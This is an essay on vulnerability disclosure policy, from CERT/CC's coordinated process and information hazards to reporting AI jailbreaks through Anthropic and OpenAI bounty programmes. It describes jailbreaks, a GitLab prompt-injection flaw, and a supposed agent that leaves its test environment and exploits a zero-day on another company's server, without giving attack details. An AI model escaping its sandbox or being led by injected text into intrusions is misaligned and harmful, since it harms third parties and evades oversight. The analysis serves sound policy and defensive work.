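# Disclosing AI Security Flaws and Incidents: Outside Scrutiny Against Information Hazards

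## How security flaws are disclosed, and what is different about AI

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker can use to make the system do what its owner forbids. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting such a weakness to the vendor (the company or project that makes the product), to the people who run the product, and eventually to the public. Security researchers and vendors have argued for decades about who should be told first and how long everyone else should wait. AI now complicates that argument because AI systems have flaws of their own, AI agents can break into other people's systems, and AI models have become good at finding weaknesses in ordinary software.

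Most of the facts a defender needs are also facts an attacker wants. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom would call working attack code a data hazard. Merely reporting that a certain kind of attack works creates an idea hazard, because a skilled reader can fill in the details. Singling out one old, published weakness as especially useful creates an attention hazard, even though it reveals no new facts. Secrecy also carries a risk, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide something may conclude that it is worth finding. Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not settle how they compare with the benefits of publishing.

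### Secrecy, full publication and coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a vulnerability can keep it quiet, publish everything immediately, or tell the vendor privately and publish later. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has dealt with all three. Its staff say it has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988.

Vendors sometimes prefer secrecy and enforce it with non-disclosure agreements. Governments also keep some vulnerabilities to themselves, and US agencies decide which ones to reveal through an internal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. One objection to secrecy is that somebody else may find the same flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds another, that researchers often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act when there is no responsible route to publication.

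Under full disclosure, the finder immediately publishes every detail of the flaw, including a proof of concept (an example that demonstrates the attack), and gives the vendor a day's warning at most. This is probably reckless for a bug in millions of phones, but many open-source projects handle their own security bugs publicly so that as many people as possible can examine the problem and test the fix.

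Coordinated disclosure is the compromise, and CERT/CC favours it in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*. The finder tells the vendor about the flaw, and both keep quiet until an agreed date, a period called the embargo. Users then typically learn that the problem exists and how to fix it, while the attack code stays private. Withholding the code deals with the data hazard better than with the idea hazard. An attacker can still compare the old code with the patched code and work out what changed, so holding back the details gives users little more than some time to install the update.

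### One bug, from private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that a widely used login library accepts forged signatures. The steps in this example are the ones CERT/CC follows.

She first writes to the library's maintainers. If they answer and fix the bug, no third party needs to be involved. If they don't reply within about two weeks, or many vendors' products contain the same code, or the flaw could cause damage on a national scale, CERT/CC may agree to coordinate. She asks for that help through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a secure web platform. Carnegie Mellon hosts it and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. The reporter, coordinators and vendors discuss the bug there, and each vendor marks its own product as affected, unaffected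 or unknown. By default, CERT/CC lets only its coordinators see a vendor's status before publication.

CISA is taking over part of the platform's role. According to its notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, a successor called VINCE-NT is scheduled for 17 September 2026, and anyone who wants CISA itself to handle a report must use VINCE-NT after 17 November.

Staff at CERT/CC try to verify the report. They decline some valid reports because the bug is minor or they lack the time. If they accept one, they contact the vendor and begin an embargo, which by default ends 45 days after the first attempt at contact. They then publish whether or not a patch exists. They consider 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubt that a shorter one would help. They publish sooner if there is evidence that attackers are using the bug, and later if the fix requires changes to a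 standard or to the core of an operating system.

While the maintainers write and test a patch, more people learn about the flaw. Other vendors that build on the library need the patch in advance. CERT/CC also tells outside experts, its sponsors, and critical-infrastructure sites it believes are at risk, provided it trusts them. So even in the most routine case, a coordinator has to decide which users should get an early warning, and the general public hears last.

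Before publication, the bug gets an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains and CISA funds. The catalogue holds one record per vulnerability, so engineers who cite the same identifier know they mean the same bug, as the CVE Program's *About CVE* explains. If the vendor is authorised to issue these identifiers, as a CVE Numbering Authority, it issues its own; otherwise CERT/CC does. One or two weeks before publication, the vendor and the researcher receive the draft advisory for comment.

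They all publish on the agreed day. CERT/CC publishes its advisories in its *Vulnerability Notes Database*. One of them, VU#762428 of 28 September 2026, describes a real bug much like the invented one, a way around signature checks in the Authlib library. A good advisory gives the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, the remedy, and whether anyone has exploited the bug, according to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The agencies advise vendors against silent fixes, which are repairs the vendor never mentions, because customers who don't know why an update matters are far less likely to install it.

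A CVE number only names a vulnerability. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether to fix it first. This limit matters more as the catalogue grows. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relays a forecast of roughly 66,000 new vulnerabilities for the year, more than 46% above the original estimate, and lists AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting among the causes.

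The embargo is only a promise, and CERT/CC tells the researcher that she can break it at any time. CISA and its partners add in their joint guide that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the bug independently, and that embargoes with many participants tend to leak.

Some open-source developers think AI has made the promise close to worthless. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a fellow mailing-list contributor, Jacob Bachmeyer, who argued that any language model will give a similar answer to the next person with a similar question, so developers should treat whatever it finds as already public. Bachmeyer presented this as an assumption, but there is some support for it. At the CVE Program forum, Ken Williams of Broadcom said that organisations find bugs internally and then receive the same findings from outsiders months later.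 That gap is longer than 45 days, however. If it is typical, a short embargo still does some good, but long ones look hard to defend.

### Flaws in AI, incidents involving AI, and flaws that AI finds

People tend to discuss the cases of 2025 and 2026 as one subject. They concern three different things.

An AI flaw is any behaviour of an AI system outside its intended use that can cause harm, whether or not a software engineer would call it a vulnerability. The standard example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. For AI flaws, the model's developer has the role of the vendor.

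A security incident is an event in which an intruder, human or AI, got into a system or misused it. There may be nothing left to patch, and the affected party (the company, agency or person exposed) wants an account of what the agent did and which data it touched. The best evidence is usually the transcript, which records what the agent reasoned, wrote and did during its task. The AI's developer often holds the transcript and may be the one at fault.

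AI models also find weaknesses in other people's software. These are ordinary vulnerabilities that a vendor can patch, so the 45-day routine applies. But more of them arrive at once, and someone else with a similar model could more easily find the same one. The best-known finder is Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* mentions Anthropic as a candidate to issue CVE numbers itself, and the CVE Program has drawn up a six-month pilot to give leading AI laboratories that role. A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher is harder to handle because no single vendor can patch it. Everyone who uses the cipher has to switch to another, which can take years.

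One episode can involve all of these. An agent might stray outside its test environment, find a zero-day (a vulnerability the vendor does not know of or has not yet fixed) in the software on another company's server, and use it to get in. The agent's developer would then have an AI flaw to correct, the software's vendor would have a bug to patch, and the company with the server would have an incident to investigate. The vendor may reasonably want the bug kept quiet for six weeks, while the company needs to know about the break-in immediately.

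### Why AI flaws fit the software routine badly

Some AI flaws go through the ordinary disclosure process. A record republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes one in GitLab, a platform for developing software. An attacker could use prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an AI tool will later read) to read private material. A researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty, a programme that pays for such reports. The record lists the affected and fixed versions and rates the severity as medium, 6.4 out of 10.

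It went smoothly because GitLab could fix the product it had built around a model. NVIDIA staff argue that the real vulnerabilities usually lie in the frameworks and applications that load a model, and that giving an individual model a CVE number is in most cases a mistake. The CVE Program's AI working group has taken a similar position in a draft playbook, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. They may well be right about most reports, but this approach doesn't help with a jailbreak, where the problem is the model's own behaviour and changing the application around it may not fix it.

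AI flaws were known to be hard to patch before ChatGPT existed. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) traced the difficulty to how machine-learning models are made. A bug in ordinary software is usually in a specific place in the code, where a small change removes it. A model is shaped by training on data, so there is rarely a faulty line to correct. Their main example was image recognition, where subtle noise added to a picture can fool the system. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness needed extra training on over a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the same kind of attack still worked more than half the time. Hardening a model against one attack may also expose it to another. Lohn and Hoffman also noted that OpenAI found a bug affecting its GPT-3 model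 but decided that it did not justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. A developer today would more likely add a filter or a short extra round of training, which costs far less but also makes an attack harder without removing its cause.

Lohn and Hoffman concluded from this that disclosure is aimed at the wrong audience. If the vendor can't repair the flaw, users most need to hear about it, because they can at least decide what to trust the system with. They noted that the British government had a policy of not disclosing vulnerabilities in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one hole in it gains nothing. If the same reasoning were applied to AI models, many flaws would stay secret indefinitely.

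Their advice on attack code has aged less well. They thought disclosures of AI flaws should include more working exploits, because attacks on machine learning were brittle and seldom worked outside the laboratory. They had in mind attacks such as a pattern painted on a missile launcher, which fails when a camera views it from the wrong angle. A jailbreak written in plain English doesn't have this limitation, and anyone can paste it into a chat window.

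A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and then it is unclear which developers the finder should tell. Conventional software has this problem too, but when many products share a faulty library, a coordinator can look for the products that contain it. Two models vulnerable to the same jailbreak may share no component, so the finder has to test each model separately. If the finder tells only one developer, the others remain exposed, but a leak becomes more likely if they are all told.

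Proving that an AI flaw exists is also difficult, because a model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, compare this to a spam filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is close to useless, but a simple method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Most AI flaws fall between these two cases, and whether they count is a statistical question. Outsiders have trouble answering it because most people use a model through the developer's servers and can't see which version they are using. Once the developer changes the model, nobody outside can reproduce the problem or check that the change fixed it.

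This leaves much room for dispute over what counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues proposed a broad definition, any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, and an adjudication process to settle disputes over it. They recognised that both researchers and vendors could abuse the vagueness. A researcher could compile ordinary errors into a damning report, and a vendor could dismiss a valid report by saying that the system operates within normal parameters, which no outsider can verify. In 2023 OpenAI avoided the dispute by excluding problems in the AI itself from its bug bounty.

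Even the official record has been inconsistent. Researchers found ways around two security products that relied on machine learning, Proofpoint's email filter and Cylance's malware detector, and both findings entered the official systems under 2019 numbers. The attack on Proofpoint's filter, which required collecting many messages and their scores to build a copy of the model, received a CVE number. The weakness in Cylance's detector received a CERT/CC advisory but no CVE number.

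## The case for publishing and the case for restraint

Somebody has to decide whether publishing a finding will do more good than harm, whether or not it gets a CVE number. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, which favors publishing, while the old wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" favors secrecy. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when each slogan is right.

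### Swire's account of when disclosure helps

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, began with the example of a leaf-covered pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit may well stop the first intruder, but it won't stop the second if the first survives and tells his friends. Computer attacks are usually more like the later visits, because a hacker can probe the same firewall or program repeatedly with almost no effort and then post what he learned online. A defence that depends on surprise therefore soon stops working. Swire made an exception for surveillance, since an intruder can walk past a hidden camera every night without learning that it is there.

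Swire developed this into a general model in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. Its two variables are how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Under the model, information should be published if disclosure mostly helps defenders, as open-source programmers do, and kept secret if it mostly helps attackers, as armies do. If disclosure helps neither side much, the information is effectively already public and the choice hardly matters. The difficult case is when disclosure would help both sides a lot, as with most serious vulnerabilities before a patch exists. The aim then is to reach defenders without reaching attackers.

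Swire thought the open-source view rests on three assumptions: that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, that it improves the design of defences, and that it spreads those defences to others. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. He concluded that disclosure does the most good when a product has many users, nobody can contact only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to make them install a fix. An army can identify its own soldiers and give them orders, so it gains much less from publishing.

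Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity thought the comparison with physical security was wrong. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Aitel (2004) asked Swire on a mailing list, adding that a stolen chair is different. The objection is a good one, and it probably strengthens the case for publishing. The owner of a pit trap sees who falls in and can improve the trap, but a company that never notices a break-in learns nothing from it until somebody explains what to look for.

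### What publication can achieve

One argument for publishing is that outsiders catch mistakes. In a small example from research on disclosure itself, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted in *Taking Stock* how often different people independently find the same vulnerability. The paper went through peer review and months of circulation, but two mistakes were found after it came out in July. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the apparent duplicates for the Chrome browser came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same bug twice. They had also applied their rates to the US National Security Agency's secret stock of vulnerabilities, about which they had no data. They still believed their figures for the Firefox browser were sound, but after a fuller check they lowered those too, from 17.1% to 14%.

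The main conclusion still held, but peer reviewers had missed the errors. Anyone could check the corrected figures because the authors had put their records and scripts online. They could not have done so from a press release that gave only the headline percentage. Similarly, outsiders need the transcript to check an AI company's account of a security incident.

Publication also puts pressure on vendors to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to estimate the effect. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source companies. The study was observational, and the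 flaws people publish may differ from the ones they keep quiet, but the effect is large and unsurprising. It applies only to flaws that the vendor knows how to fix.

A vendor can't fix a flaw in widely used software without disclosing something about it, however little the vendor announces. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a vulnerability that had not been public, and then gradually declined. When the vulnerability was already public, patching it reduced attacks. The spike is what one would expect if attackers read patches to find out what changed.

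Other defenders need information too. A hospital's security team can't search its logs for signs of an attack it has never heard of. It needs to know which versions are vulnerable, how to work around the problem and what traces an intruder leaves. It can usually manage without a working exploit, although having one helps to test whether a fix works. This is a strong argument for publishing some information, but a fairly weak one for publishing everything. Private warnings to trusted organisations are a partial substitute, but small organisations rarely receive them.

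Publication also lets the public judge the party that discloses. Bostrom, who generally takes the dangers of information seriously, quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's complaint that people with access to secrets owe much of their power to that access, and so tend to see publication as a threat to national security. An AI company that investigates its own model's break-in has a similar conflict of interest. If it concludes that the harm was slight, customers have to take its word unless someone else sees the evidence.

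But this kind of openness can make people less candid. Bostrom also cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members seemed to voice less dissent after the Fed began to publish detailed transcripts of their meetings. Engineers who expect their internal messages to be made public may write fewer of them. This risk is a reason to let outside experts read some records in confidence, but a poor reason to withhold those records from everyone.

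### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Perhaps the most popular argument for publishing is that attackers already know about the flaws. This claim is partly testable because researchers have measured how often a second party independently rediscovers a weakness.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, got access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016, of the sort a government might want to keep for spying. FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) reported that the average one stayed secret for 6.9 years. After a year, outsiders had found about 5.7% of any given stockpile. According to CyberScoop, they had found only 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. On these figures, a government runs little risk that someone else will find a vulnerability it keeps to itself for three months.

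Herr and colleagues found a much higher rate of rediscovery. Of the 2,679 vulnerability records they examined, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one independent duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was only 3.5%, but that was two bugs out of 57. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. After three months the rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, more than ten and twenty times the RAND figure.

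The two teams studied different bugs. RAND's collection came from a group that looked for vulnerabilities it could use, and it probably contained many that were hard to find. Herr and colleagues used bugs reported to vendors, some of which must have been easy to find. Data from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd are consistent with this, since its researchers duplicated 16.9% of the most severe bugs and 28.1% of those one severity level down.

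Both designs also miss some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could count one only if the second finder made the bug public, which excluded any foreign intelligence agency that kept the bug secret. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the vendor released a patch, after which people have little reason to report the bug. Even the most famous rediscovery was missed. Two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug within days of each other after it had been in the code for years, but the project's records list only one of them. Other errors inflate the counts, because bug hunters follow each other's work and so aren't fully independent, and a few report the same bug under several names to collect more than one reward.

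Outsiders can't check RAND's side of the comparison. Motherboard noted in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that Ablon and Bogart did not say who gave them the collection. Herr and colleagues objected that the collection's small size and continued secrecy make the result very difficult to review or replicate.

Even the higher estimates don't show that attackers know about a typical bug. About 87% of the vulnerabilities that Herr and colleagues studied had no second report, and many of the people who reported the rest were honest researchers. The argument is stronger for a large stock of bugs than for a single one. Android had 287 serious vulnerabilities on record in 2016. At a rediscovery rate of 21.9%, Google should have expected other people to find 63 of them, without knowing which ones.

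All these figures describe people looking for bugs before 2018. If Bachmeyer is right that language models give different people similar answers, then models such as Claude Mythos Preview have made these figures too low and shortened the time an embargo is useful, though it is hard to say by how much.

### What attackers gain from publication

One argument for restraint is that published details save attackers work. RAND's exploit writers took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working attack, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Publishing the finished code saves a similar expert about three weeks, and it helps a novice far more, because the novice might never have managed to write it.

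Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, place the people who gain most from a disclosure in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use the information but not to have found it themselves. A top intelligence agency may be too capable to need the publication, and a careless teenager may not understand it. What the discloser releases changes who is in the zone. A research insight mainly helps fairly skilled attackers, while ready-made code also helps people with almost no skill.

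AI agents probably strengthen both the case for restraint and the case for publishing. They help unskilled people use published details, as the title of Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues' *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) suggests, which makes publication more dangerous. They also help people find the same flaws without any publication, which makes secrecy less useful. AI progress alone therefore doesn't show whether everyone should publish more or less.

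Some flaws have no practical fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publication was normal in his own field, where programmers can send out a patch over the internet, but someone has to change a lock by hand. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to show that a publishing norm that makes sense in one field can do harm in another. They also point out that some knowledge helps attackers but not defenders, such as a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which is useful for making a bomb but not for building a bunker.

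Lohn and Hoffman's argument for warning people who use unfixable AI models also applies to locks. A landlord who learns about the master key can move the valuables to a room with a separate lock. The disagreement is mostly about whether users can do anything useful with a warning. If they can switch off a feature or stop relying on a product, a warning protects them even without a patch, but otherwise it may help mainly the attackers.

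Restraint can extend to withholding the news that a weakness exists. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for the risk that a general idea is harmful even without the details. His best example is the atomic bomb, since showing that one was possible made others more likely to succeed in building one. A researcher who knows that a problem has a solution will keep going when another would give up. For most software the effect is small, because everyone already assumes that a browser has undiscovered bugs. It could be much larger for a cipher that experts had considered safe, because a specialist might be able to work out where to look from the algorithm's name alone.

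### Whether the norms of software apply to AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version because it worried people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Its critics also used arguments from computer security. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and released it, arguing that defenders need to study the attack. Two master's students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of the students objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several.

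Shevlane and Dafoe argued that both sides had borrowed conclusions from computer security along with its vocabulary. Publishing a software vulnerability often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it with little effort. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the bug themselves. If these things aren't true of AI research, publishing it may be a bad idea even though publishing software bugs is a good one.

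They thought that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to patch. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, relying on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody wants to give up. Detectors for AI output are a commonly proposed defence, but the Grover team found that when they filtered out the articles a detector could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect, at least until the detector trained on many of them. A detector for fake voices would also have to listen to people's telephone calls.

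Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. If every researcher reasons like that, everyone publishes and nobody is responsible. They suggested asking what rule the whole field should follow. This seems right for other researchers, whom a shared norm can influence, but it doesn't apply to attackers who find the weakness themselves, because they won't follow the norm.

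Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They were writing about research that people could misuse, so their argument applies only partly to flaws and incidents. Software disclosure norms still fit the ordinary bugs that AI models find in other people's code. A jailbreak is a mixed case by their criteria. The developer can change a model on its own servers for all users at once, which favours disclosure, but the weakness may be built into the way the model works, which favours restraint. The developer can't make that change to copies that users have already downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe also considered only the security effects of publication, leaving out benefits such as scientific progress and holding laboratories to account, so a finding that publication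 hurts security would not settle whether to publish.

### Security, trade secrets and embarrassment

A company that refuses to publish something may be protecting the public, its business or its reputation. "Information hazard" can describe a risk to any of these, so a company can truthfully say that a report contains information hazards even when publishing it would threaten only the company's share price. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes the enemy hazard, where an opponent becomes more dangerous by learning something. This is what "information hazard" usually means in security. The catalogue also includes the competitiveness hazard, where a rival gains an advantage, with the loss of intellectual property as a special case, and the embarrassment hazard, where disclosure causes distress or damages a reputation.

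Swire (2005), in *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons*, treated how disclosure affects security and how it affects the organisation's competitive position as largely independent questions. A company may hide information whose release would make everyone safer, or release information that helps attackers because it wants others to adopt its product. In his 2001 draft, Swire had already argued that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same because they face no market test.

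Outsiders can sometimes tell these motives apart. Someone who claims a security reason for withholding information should be able to name the step in an attack that the information would make easier. That reason should also weaken once users have installed a fix, while commercial value and embarrassment can remain. Someone worried only about attackers should have little objection to showing the material in confidence to competent outsiders with no stake in the result. These tests are not conclusive, because an unfixed flaw can be a real security reason for secrecy for years, and the same document can contain both an attack method and an admission of negligence.

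Data breaches show why organisations should not decide alone whether to disclose their security failures. If a company loses its customers' records, the customers bear much of the harm, so the company has too little reason to tell them. Swire proposed requiring companies to send letters to individuals after serious breaches and to report lesser ones to an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

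### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the arguments easier to compare. Suppose the expected number of attacks equals the attack rate multiplied by the time the weakness stays open. If the finder withholds the weakness, attackers occasionally discover it themselves, and it stays open for two years until the vendor happens to replace the code. If the finder publishes it, attacks become twenty times as frequent, but the vendor starts work on a fix.

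| Decision | Attacks per year | Years exposed | Expected attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Withhold | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Publish, with a fix in 0.05 years | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Publish, with no fix for a year | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Withhold, after AI makes discovery easier | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If a fix takes 0.05 years, or about 18 days, publication halves the expected number of attacks, because attacks come twenty times as often but the exposure is one-fortieth as long. The break-even point is a fix in 0.1 years, roughly five weeks. If the fix takes a full year, publication leads to ten times as many attacks as secrecy, so the finder should withhold.

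Now suppose that AI helps attackers find the weakness without any publication, and the rate under secrecy rises from 0.15 to 2 a year. Withholding then leads to 4 expected attacks, and publishing is again better, even with the slow fix, if the rate after publication stays at 3. If AI also helps attackers exploit what they read and pushes that rate above 4, withholding is better. The choice depends on the ratio between the two rates, which nobody has measured well. Measuring it is harder because, as Aitel points out, victims often don't notice attacks that use a secret weakness.

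The model wrongly treats every attack as equally harmful. An attacker who can find a secret weakness without help is probably more skilled than one who copies code from the internet, and may go after more valuable targets. In the original case with a slow fix, publication causes ten times as many attacks, so it would still be the better choice if the average attack on a secret weakness did more than ten times the damage of the average attack on a published one. In the model, exposure also ends for everyone on the day the fix appears, although many users take months to install it. The model leaves out the errors that outsiders catch and the public's ability to judge the discloser, which are both benefits of publication.

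A larger omission is that the finder can instead tell the vendor privately. If the vendor then produces a fix in 0.1 years without public pressure, the expected number of attacks before the fix is 0.15 times 0.1, or 0.015. That is a tenth of the figure for the best case of immediate publication, and this difference is the basic argument for coordinated disclosure. The advantage shrinks if the vendor ignores the finder and disappears if no vendor can fix the problem.

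She can also publish only part of what she knows. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest releasing results, code and easy-to-use tools separately, with defensive tools first. Suppose an advisory with a workaround but no attack method attracts one attack a year instead of three, and the workaround protects half the users. If there is no fix for a year, that gives 0.5 expected attacks. This is far fewer than the 3 from full publication, but still more than the 0.30 from keeping quiet, unless AI has already raised the rate of attacks on secret weaknesses.

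## Reporting jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models

Coordinated disclosure works only if the vendor accepts the report, tries to fix the flaw and eventually lets the finder talk about it. Someone who finds a jailbreak can't count on any of this. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. A researcher who discovers one may have different options for reporting it, and may or may not ever be allowed to describe it in public, depending on which company made the model and what the forbidden requests are about.

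### Where an outsider can report a flaw

At Anthropic, ordinary software bugs go to the general bug bounty, which replaced an older disclosure programme that is now closed to new reports. In the bounty's policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they discover, and asks them to coordinate the timing. But it also tells them to reveal nothing to anyone, including that a vulnerability exists, until the company has confirmed in writing, so the company controls the date rather than the researcher or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

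Anthropic has a newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the programme as markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

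The rules are much tighter for jailbreaks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but researchers have to apply, and those accepted must sign an NDA. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. The terms set no end date for this restriction.

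OpenAI has a similar arrangement, and its participants also sign an NDA. In July, the company turned a temporary competition into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Under the April terms, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the NDA covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

| Channel | What it accepts | When the finder may publish |
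|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general bug bounty | Software vulnerabilities | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | The NDA covers all findings |

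At other companies, a researcher may find no proper channel for reporting a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found that a user can label an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI offers an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

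Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits partly explains companies' silence. Acknowledging a report creates a record that a victim's lawyers could later use to show negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular silence, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a shortage of staff to answer reports.

### Why the biology programmes are secret

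Neither company says much about why it needs an NDA. Anthropic's stated reason is "to protect Program confidentiality", which does little to explain why the programme needs to be confidential.

A better argument for confidentiality is that a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons is a data hazard in Bostrom's sense. Participants in Anthropic's programme also receive the harmful questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer, and may learn how its classifiers screen requests and answers. All of this could help an attacker, and the public can do very little with an early warning because people can't protect themselves from a pathogen by installing a patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the company fixes it could cause serious harm.

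But this argument doesn't justify a permanent ban on discussing jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Discussing them still carries risks, because the same technique may work on a rival's model or a small variation may get past the fix. But the risk to a rival's users is a reason to tell the rival, and on a plain reading of Anthropic's terms, the finder needs Anthropic's consent to do that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous and think the NDAs do more to protect the companies' reputations than to protect the public.

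One explanation for the more open treatment of hacking jailbreaks is outside pressure. The US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities, so Anthropic had an incentive to show that it took reports seriously. A more principled reason is probably that defenders can use the information. If a jailbroken model finds vulnerabilities in software, vendors can patch them, but biology has no equivalent to patching.

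Secrecy may also drive away the researchers the programmes need. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Many jailbreakers post their findings on the social network X, and an NDA defeats its purpose if it pushes a researcher to do the same.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

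Developers usually decide which jailbreak reports earn a reward and how much to pay. Anthropic pays for biology jailbreaks on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI's April competition set a clearer standard for success, requiring a single prompt to get the model to answer all five biology questions in a fresh conversation without triggering moderation, but OpenAI still had discretion over smaller awards for partial success.

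A developer has an incentive to rate reported flaws as less severe, because companies like to announce that their models have withstood outside attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of the leading companies, finds that developers listen but dispute the severity and decide for themselves when to fix the flaws.

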